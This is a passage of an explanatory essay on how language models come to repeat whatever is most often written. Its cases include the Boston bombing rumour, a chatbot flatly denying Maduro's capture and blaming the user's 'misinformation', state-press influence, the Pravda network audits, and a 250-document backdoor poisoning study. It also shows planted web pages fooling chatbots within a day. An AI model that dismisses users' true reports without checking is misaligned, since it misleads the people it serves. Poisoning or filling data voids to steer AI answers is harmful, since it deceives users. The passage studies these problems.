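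Nobody has established where the 2:43 tweet came from. Police had not named Tripathi on the scanner. An officer had spelled out another name, "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in an unrelated matter, and the tweet misreported this as a first suspect called Mike Mulugeta, with Tripathi as the second. In the wording that Starbird and colleagues recorded, only the second tweet mentions the scanner, so the copy seemed better sourced than the original. According to Longreads, a television journalist posted the second tweet, and users retweeted it more than a thousand times within minutes. A BuzzFeed reporter then passed the claim to 90,000 followers and added that Reddit had been right.

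That last remark shows how a rumour can seem to confirm itself. If the police had named Tripathi, that would have been strong, separate evidence for the resemblance Reddit users had noticed. Without it, the evidence was still a few people's impression of grainy photographs. Reporters from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters tried to reach the family, as checking usually requires. But at least one reporter, from another outlet, left the family a voicemail that treated the scanner story as fact.

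Starbird and colleagues classed 22,819 tweets about Tripathi as misinformation and 4,485 as corrections, so 84 per cent of the tweets that took a side were wrong. The rumour still ended better than most. Corrections were catching up with it before the FBI's announcement and continued long afterwards. A false story from the same week, that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the marathon, drew 90,668 false tweets and 2,046 corrections, or about 44 to 1, and it kept circulating after the corrections had faded. An official announcement with the right names may well explain the difference, since it gave people another answer to repeat, but gaps in the Twitter data make it hard to be sure.

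This happened again in December 2025, when influencers accused a student of committing a fatal shooting at Brown University, although police had never named the student as a suspect. Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025) notes that such accusations are very rarely corrected, and that the corrections seldom spread as far as the accusations.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

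A model that distrusts sensational claims about the last few hours can reject true ones, as happened on 3 January 2026. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early that morning and flew him out of the country, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported. A little before nine, WIRED asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* gives their answers and, where known, the knowledge cutoffs of the models behind them.

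| System | Reported cutoff | Search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (5.1) | September 2024 | Apparently none | Denied the invasion and the capture |
| Perplexity | Unknown model | Unclear | Denied both and suggested misinformation |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | January 2025 | Yes, after first stating that it had no such information | Confirmed the event, with ten news sources |
| Gemini (3) | January 2025 | Yes | Confirmed the event, with fifteen sources |

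When asked about Maduro's January 2026 capture, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. It had treated the lack of a report in its training text as evidence against the capture. But that text ended in September 2024, so it would contain no report whether or not the capture happened, and the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 1. The thousands of older pages that describe Maduro as president also have a ratio of 1, for the same reason.

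WIRED called this expected behaviour, given the model's cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees, and its argument is stronger. Claude and Gemini had cutoffs about a year before the raid and still answered correctly. When researchers at the Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, put WIRED's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers infer that ChatGPT first failed because it did not search. Chatbots don't search for every query, because searching costs money and slows the reply. Software decides when to search, and the companies do not disclose how. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a weaker model.

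The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found that ChatGPT's answer had already been corrected a couple of hours after WIRED's test. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, he supposes that OpenAI had patched this one problem by hand. If so, the Tow Center's later success would be weaker evidence of how ChatGPT normally decides to search. Either way, ChatGPT's original answer was wrong because it hadn't searched, since news outlets had already reported the capture when WIRED asked.

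A search would also have found different evidence in the two cases. For Tripathi, it would have returned thousands of posts that led back to an unexplained tweet. For Maduro, it would have returned President Trump's announcement of the capture, followed by the attorney general's news of an indictment. Both officials belong to one government, so their statements do not count as two independent reports. But the Venezuelan government, which had strong reason to deny the capture if it could, was disputing the Americans' motives, not the capture itself. Agreement between two hostile governments that an event happened is much better evidence than many posts repeating one tweet.

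Chatbots with search have improved quickly at answering questions about recent news. When Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, most of them seemed unaware of it for the first hour, according to the Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC stories published the same day. Four of the six were right more than 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 was right 85 per cent. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 89 to 97 per cent with search and 51 to 61 per cent without it. More than 70 per cent of the errors arose because a system found the wrong source or no relevant one.

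These scores are generous in two respects. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 per cent on average when the chatbots had no answer options to choose from. The test also measures how well a system finds the news. The researchers took their correct answers from the BBC's same-day stories, so a chatbot that repeated a mistaken first report, like the one from Dunmoor, would have scored a point.

Suzgun and colleagues also added small falsehoods to some questions, like those a user might introduce by misremembering a story. Systems that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored 19 to 70 per cent on these, and the system that accepted the false premise most often did so 64 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was therefore right to consider that WIRED's premise might be false, but it should have checked before rejecting it.

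### Errors that spread by citation

Scholars have more time than reporters and are supposed to cite their sources. Citations make copying easier to trace, but they don't always prevent it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this belief and the 675 citations they used as support.

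Ten papers contained the experimental data that mattered most. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten papers. The bias was against the findings rather than particular researchers, since two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones.

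Most of the claim's growth came from papers with no data on the question. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of references that link one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, and the number of supportive paths rose 777-fold to 220,553. There were 28 paths for the critical view. Ninety-five per cent of all paths ran through four review articles by one research group, so a reader who followed the references from almost anywhere would arrive at the same few papers.

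Some citations also misreported their sources. One laboratory found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this as confirmation. An early paper suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it in support of the unqualified claim that they come first. These errors need not have been deliberate. An author short of space can drop a "may", and the next author has no reason to put it back.

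Greenberg's study does not show that the claim was false. When he simulated a network in which authors also cited the critical evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authoritative, which would have left readers with roughly balanced evidence. He studied only one claim, in his own field, so his figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in science generally. But they show how much a count of papers can differ from the evidence, even when every paper has passed peer review. More than 200 articles had stated the belief, although the data supporting it came mainly from one laboratory.

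A correction can spread in the same way. Many people have read that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point, which made its iron content look ten times too high. The anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal became curious about this claim after reading it in a 1995 medical article by K. Sune Larsson (quoted in Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?*), which cited a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin. In *Academic Urban Legends* (2014), Rekdal found that Hamblin's account was vague and undocumented, though many authors had repeated it in journals and books.

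Four years earlier, *Spinach Iron and Popeye* (Sutton, 2010) had used papers and news reports from the 1930s to undermine the decimal-point story. It offered other explanations for the exaggerated figures, including contamination during the analysis and confusion between fresh and dried spinach. Versions of the story also give different dates. Larsson placed the myth in the 1930s, while the version summarised by The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, places the error in the 1890s. The blog's writer admits to having believed the story. People look knowledgeable when they repeat a correction, which may be why so few checked this one. A false correction like this may also mislead a model that has learned to prefer pages with words such as "myth" and "debunked".

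In both cases the citations led back to an origin, but on Wikipedia they can form a circle. In 2008 an American student edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it is also called the Brazilian aardvark, a name the student had made up. As Eric Randall recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014, the name later appeared in British newspapers and a university press book, and the Wikipedia article came to cite one of the newspapers as evidence. A reader who checks that reference finds a respectable source that agrees with the article. Only the dates reveal the circle, because nobody seems to have used the name before the student's edit. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so that edit can still be found, but a crawler that stores only the current page doesn't capture it.

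### Retracted papers

A journal that retracts a paper publishes a notice and usually marks its own copy, but articles that already cite the paper stay unchanged, and new articles often cite it too. *Post retraction citations in context* examines citations of a study of an Alzheimer's-related gene that the journal *Cell* published in 2010 and retracted in 2014 because of problems with its images. It covers 33 articles that cited the study in 2015 and 2016, and most of their citations were positive. The researchers who ran the study had maintained in the retraction notice that their conclusions still held, which may explain some of this. A retracted paper's claim may still be true for other reasons, but readers need to know that the paper no longer supports it.

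Chatbots often fail to mention that a paper has been retracted. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for research did not get all five right for any paper. In the overviews and article lists, the tools presented retracted work without a warning for between 2 and 8 of the 15 topics.

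The scoring was strict, in that one wrong answer in five failed the whole paper and "heavily criticized" did not count as "retracted". But someone planning a study or treating a patient needs to know whether a paper has been retracted, not just that it was criticized. The researchers could not determine why the tools failed. They suggest that some research tools search databases that their makers seldom update, which would fit the poor results of the tools one might expect to do best.

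A model that is better at finding sources can also rely more on retracted ones. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models on 93 questions, each drawn from a different retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying the paper behind a question, and it based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted work, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. The questions were unusually likely to lead to retracted papers, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. But they suggest that after finding a paper, a model should check separately whether it has been retracted.

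### When careful experts turn out to be wrong

An expert consensus can be wrong even when everyone has examined the evidence properly, unlike in the cases so far, where somebody failed to check. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. They knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die and that the drugs reduced these beats, so it was reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. It reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

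Researchers call it a medical reversal when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less, or than what doctors did before. In a 2019 paper in *eLife*, Diana Herrera-Perez, Alyson Haslam and colleagues went through more than 3,000 randomised trials from three leading medical journals and found 396 reversals, or about 13 per cent.

The 13 per cent is a share of trials, many of which test new treatments and so have no established practice to overturn. It does not mean that 13 per cent of medicine is wrong. An earlier count, published by Vinay Prasad and colleagues in 2013, separated tests of new treatments from tests of established practice. Of the 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established practice, 146 (40 per cent) reversed it, 138 upheld it and the rest were inconclusive.

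Researchers choose which practices to test, so even the 40 per cent figure doesn't measure the share of established practices that are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices don't work, and researchers have a fair idea which ones look doubtful. If they test half of the bad practices and a tenth of the good ones, they run 50 tests of bad practices and 90 of good ones. About 36 per cent of the trials then produce a reversal, although only 10 per cent of the practices are bad. The reversal rate can also be too low, if the worst errors are in practices so familiar that nobody thinks of testing them. Reversal counts are therefore good evidence that confident medical opinion can be wrong, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it is.

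Doctors may have been reasonable to hold a view that a trial later reversed. If experts hold a hundred opinions with 90 per cent confidence, and the confidence is justified, about ten of those opinions will be wrong. Once the trial's results are published, though, the older textbooks, reviews and patient leaflets become misleading. They remain online and may outnumber the later ones for years, as the uncorrected reprints do at Dunmoor.

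Juraj Vladika and colleagues tested the effect on language models in *Facts Fade Fast* (2025). They built their questions from systematic reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question, and picked out 512 on which the consensus had changed. All eight models relied on outdated knowledge for some of them. Searching does not always correct this, because it may return the older review. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that models that already had newer information often went back to an old answer when the prompt included an outdated passage.

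## Coordinated narratives and topics with few sources

People can create a majority of texts on purpose, whereas nobody planned the errors that spread through the Dunmoor reprints or the papers on muscle disease. In another invented example, the contractor that maintains the Dunmoor footbridge sets up 200 websites that each report that the bridge passed its last inspection. Only one web page carries the inspector's report, which records a failure. The text consensus is 99.5 per cent in the contractor's favour, though each answer comes from only one source. The contractor would have claimed a pass whatever the inspector found, so the 200 pages together have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

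If the inspector's report weren't online, one website would be enough. A government in the contractor's position could order newspapers to print the claim and forbid them to print the report. A few actors can therefore produce an apparent majority by adding texts, choosing a subject others have written little about, or stopping others from writing.

These texts can reach a chatbot's answer by three routes, and each can fail at several points. The slowest route is through training data. A crawler must find and read the page, and the page must get past the developer's filters. The model must then learn the claim despite whatever else the corpus contains, and still repeat it after post-training when asked a relevant question. This can take years, but once the model has learned the claim, it is hard to remove.

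A page can affect a model's answers much faster through search, sometimes within a day. This happens only if the software runs a search, the page ranks near the top of the results, and the model relies on the page rather than warning the user about it. Developers can prevent this by blocking the site, at least until the same text appears on another one.

A government that controls its country's press can influence language models without intending to, because what newspapers print and leave out affects both the models' training data and their search results. This influence is strongest when most people who write in the country's language live under that government, because few texts from elsewhere can contradict the official account.

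### Control of a country's press

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of this third route, five of them about China. The researchers had two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

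The researchers first looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long runs of words with the state-coordinated articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked official websites would miss most of them. The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this comparison counted copies of the state's text and not copies of Wikipedia's. When the researchers looked for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

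Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. They therefore very probably saw this text in training, though perhaps in copies on unofficial sites.

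The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data and measured the effect. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text, on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or general Chinese web pages. They then asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics and used another model to judge whether its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the answers were judged more favourable almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the training had no effect.

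All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect, so part of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind and the scripts added to it. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. Training on the scripts also shifted answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

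The effect is probably smaller in a commercial model than in the experiment. Llama 2 was trained on the new articles last, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most. A developer who mixed the same articles into a much larger corpus might see a smaller change. Waight and colleagues therefore present this study as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

In the fourth study, researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the country 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 per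 cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again tended to be more favourable in Chinese.

These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable than the other, but not by how much. A favourable answer may also be true, and English-language writing about China has its own slants. The studies are therefore good evidence that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't establish which answer is closer to the truth.

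The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in the national language. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It appeared only for questions about the country itself.

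This result is correlational. Countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth, in how much their citizens write online, and in what citizens dare to write even without an editor. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six. Their argument is persuasive because the China studies trace the text from the corpus to the models' memory and then find the expected difference in the models' answers. But nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state's articles to see how much of the difference would disappear.

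The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since rerun the main ones with newer models for a companion website by Waight and colleagues. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China in both languages. Because the method compares answers between languages, it would miss even strong influence that made a model equally favourable in both. A developer could also remove the difference by translating every question into English, without removing the influence.

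Outlets that the state doesn't own can still draw on those it does, so counting outlets can overstate the number of independent sources. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimates how often one outlet's use of a quotation causes another to use it. It estimates that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after a state-controlled one had, the earlier use caused the later one in an average of 24.2 per cent of cases. The figure for Echo of Moscow, a radio station the study gives as an example of an independent outlet, was about the same.

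Censorship is harder to detect than copying because it leaves no text to compare. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing some Russian-language text on selected topics from the training data for this reason. It gives the example of Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda", which effectively make it a crime to disagree in public with the state's position. If the law punishes one answer, that answer is about as likely to be missing from the corpus if it is true as if it is false, so its absence is little evidence against it. Filtering is a reasonable response, but it also removes accurate reports and makes the model depend on the developer's choice of topics and sites.

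State media may also have an advantage when chatbots search the web. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, analysed a public collection of conversations with AI search tools. When users asked in a country's own language, 16.7 per cent of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0 per cent when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. In native-language answers, the tools cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic.

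The state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while the commercial ones received only 61 per cent of theirs. This difference may reflect the tools' trouble reading commercial sites rather than a preference for state media. Waight and colleagues note that state outlets often have no paywall. The sample is also small, and Carragher treats the results on AI citations as hypotheses for further testing.

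### Propaganda in the training data

A campaign that doesn't control the press has to publish its own pages and rely on crawlers to find them. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It is separate from the Russian news site Pravda.ru. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Yet one of its main English sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. This suggests that the network's operators are publishing for software, although propagandists also like to show their funders large numbers.

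*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for these pages in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so 40,000 would be 0.002 per cent of one release. That share is negligible for most subjects, but it could matter for a subject that almost nobody else has written about.

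DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, could reproduce Russian propaganda. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the Russian state broadcaster RT had published in January 2023. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times in 2023. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

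These results show that models don't necessarily memorise archived pages. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger site, or the model may have been trained on its pages without memorising them. Models memorise text mainly when it appears many times in the training data, and 17 copies of one article repeat the same text more than 10,000 different pages do. The test also cannot show whether a model accepts a claim as true. A model can recite an RT article when given its first sentence and still answer correctly when asked whether the laboratories exist.

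Some failures were accidental. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, built websites that load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it stored empty pages. But press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and the model could reproduce one from Chinese state television almost in full.

Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the audit couldn't test whether any model has learned from them. DFRLab nevertheless considers it almost certain that the archived pages will skew future models on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. Its evidence doesn't support that much confidence, given that the Doppelgänger pages had no detectable effect.

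DFRLab also cites an October 2025 study in which Anthropic and two British research bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 malicious documents can compromise even a large model. Those documents trained models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and nothing else in the corpus taught a different response to that phrase. A false claim about Ukraine, however, has to compete with everything else written about Ukraine. How many repetitions it takes to make a model treat a false claim as true is a separate question, which other training experiments address.

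### The dispute over the Pravda network

Chatbots that search the web can find Pravda pages even if they weren't trained on them. Two audits in the spring of 2025 reached very different conclusions about how often this leads to false answers. Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found false answers in only 5 per cent of cases. They attributed the chatbots' links to the network mainly to data voids, topics with so few reliable texts that a small number of pages dominates the search results. The table lists the main differences between the audits. Its details of the NewsGuard method come from a copy of the full report in the AI Incident Database.

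| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each with 3 prompts | 13 questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Style of prompt | One third neutral, one third assuming the claim is true, one third designed to produce misinformation | Yes-or-no questions with a request for sources |
| What counts as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be careful | Confirming the claim |
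| False answers | 33.55 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12 per cent) | 34 (8 per cent) |

The style of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each style, but its average of 33 per cent could reflect, say, 5 per cent for neutral prompts, 30 per cent for those that assumed the claim was true and 65 per cent for those designed to produce misinformation. The scoring also widened the gap. If a chatbot said that Zelenskyy had reportedly banned Donald Trump's social network but called the report unconfirmed, NewsGuard could count the answer as misinformation, while the other team would do so only if the chatbot confirmed the claim.

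The choice of claims also affected the results. Three of the 13 questions in the second audit were about well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers to them linked to the network. Five other questions came from the NewsGuard report. The researchers asked them on 22 April, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then a search could return articles debunking those claims, and NewsGuard's report may have added to coverage that had been sparse.

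The two audits' results are closest on the most comparable measure, the share of answers that linked to the network. Both audits had fewer independent observations than answers. The 416 answers came from asking each chatbot the same 13 questions eight times, and a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Thirteen different questions could have produced quite a different percentage.

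Neither audit gives strong evidence of what caused the false answers. About 151 of the answers in the NewsGuard audit repeated a false claim, and at most 56 of those linked to the Pravda network. Two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources, so some answers could have relied on Pravda pages without linking to them. But the network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claims on the original sites.

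In the other audit, judging by the percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. It never linked to the network. Only four false answers used a Pravda link as support. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, usually in answers that rejected the claim or treated it as unverified. However, about a third of the answers that didn't endorse the claim presented Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". Data voids may well explain these links, which appeared only for obscure questions, but they don't necessarily explain most of the false answers.

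Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network were successfully manipulating chatbots, its pages would turn up for all kinds of questions. This test seems too strict, because adding pages has the most effect where there are few others, so even a successful campaign would probably show up mainly on obscure topics. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, also argues that the two findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could aim at data voids, but they doubt that this one does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them. But a network that republishes everything will still be the only source on some subjects, even if it doesn't target them.

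At least one Russian organisation planned to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under Western sanctions. The documents include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, to promote the agency's narratives in search results and AI systems. The agency also built at least three imitations of Wikipedia, which the hosting company blocked. The documents do not measure how well these efforts worked.

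### Later audits

Later studies support the view that the results depend heavily on the topic and wording of the questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue of four chatbots in five languages. The questions covered five widely reported aspects of the war in Ukraine, such as peace talks and refugees. Of the 300 answers, 18 per cent cited a source attributed to the Russian state, but only two links to the Pravda network appeared in the whole study. Answers cited Russian state sources for 11 per cent of neutral questions, 18 per cent of biased questions, and 24 per cent of questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

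These rates measure how often sources are cited, and an answer can cite a Russian ministry to report what it claims. Citations become a problem when the user can't recognise the source. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. The article appeared alongside verified sources, and nothing in the site's name connected it to RT. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes a similar problem on Wikipedia, where editors' citations of Pravda pages make claims look better sourced than they are.

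In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that is under EU and American sanctions and is separate from the Pravda network. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including the claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). They asked five models about these claims in English, French and German, and collected 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

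In 16.6 per cent of the answers, the model endorsed the organisation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In 52 per cent, it rejected or debunked them. In another 30.9 per cent, it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, an omission but not necessarily a false answer. OpenAI objected that the study used GPT-4.1 Mini, a model for developers that it had since retired. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. These are fair objections to applying the figures to today's chatbots, though companies do build products on such models.

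The highest rates come from a study that chose its questions because they fell into data voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71 per cent. These figures include contested claims as well as false ones, so they are not error rates. But the two models come from different companies and had nearly the same rate, which suggests that their search results mattered more than differences between the models.

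None of these percentages estimates how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because every study chose questions that were likely to produce it. Together, the studies suggest that publishing millions of pages has little effect on subjects that many others cover, but that a few pages can determine a chatbot's answer on subjects that nobody else covers. Data voids and manipulation are therefore compatible explanations, because a void makes a chatbot vulnerable to whatever fills it, which may be a campaign.

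False claims in a void are also less likely to be rebutted. Thousands of articles discuss whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine, but hardly anyone would write an article to deny that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, a claim from the second Pravda audit. Fact-checkers rarely debunk claims that few people have heard. All the texts about a claim can then agree, but the lack of contradiction is almost no evidence that the claim is true, because nobody would have published a rebuttal even if it were false.

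### An invented champion and an invented disease

Anyone can create a data void by inventing something, since no earlier text will mention it. In the Namibian Sun article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes publishing a page on a personal website in 2026 that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Claude did not treat the ranking as real, but within 24 hours Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating it, though they sometimes noted that it might be a joke.

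Training can't explain this, because no company retrains and releases a model within a day. The page succeeded through search alone, and it didn't need a network of websites because no other pages competed with it. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google and ChatGPT later stopped naming Germain as a champion. The companies may have corrected the answers by hand, or their systems may have found the many new articles about the hoax, publicity that most planted claims never get.

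The second case, reported by *Nature*, involved a more serious subject and more respectable-looking sources. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and published fake papers about it, with references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* that any careful reader would have noticed. Futurism reports that Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity nevertheless presented the disease as real. ChatGPT described the disease to *Nature* as probably made up, then a few days later described it as real.

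A model could have found reasons to doubt both claims. An international championship would normally leave a list of entrants, local news reports and spectators' photographs, and a real disease would appear in medical textbooks and in papers by doctors who had treated it. The lack of such texts is evidence against these claims, though it would not be evidence against a secret laboratory, which would try to leave no public record. A chatbot that finds only one source for a supposedly public event should therefore tell the user so, and say who wrote it.

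## How training turns what is often written into what a model says

Germain's hot-dog ranking reached the chatbots through search and left the models unchanged. Pretraining does change a model, and it favors reproducing whatever the corpus contains most often. For each prediction, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually follows. The penalty is zero for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and very large for a probability close to zero. Training reduces the average penalty, called the cross-entropy.

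### Why prediction rewards frequency

Suppose a share p of the texts that answer a question give answer A, and the rest give answer B. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the remaining 1 − q, its expected penalty is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), times a constant that depends on the base of the logarithm. The slope is zero only when q = p, and the curve rises on both sides of that point. The model therefore does best when it gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the texts.

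Suppose 900 texts date the opening of the Dunmoor footbridge to 1931 and 100 date it to 1934. The table shows the training loss each of four models would have.

| Probability given to 1931 | Penalty for each text with 1931 (bits) | Penalty for each text with 1934 (bits) | Total for 1,000 texts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 3,005 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 469 |
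| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 677 |

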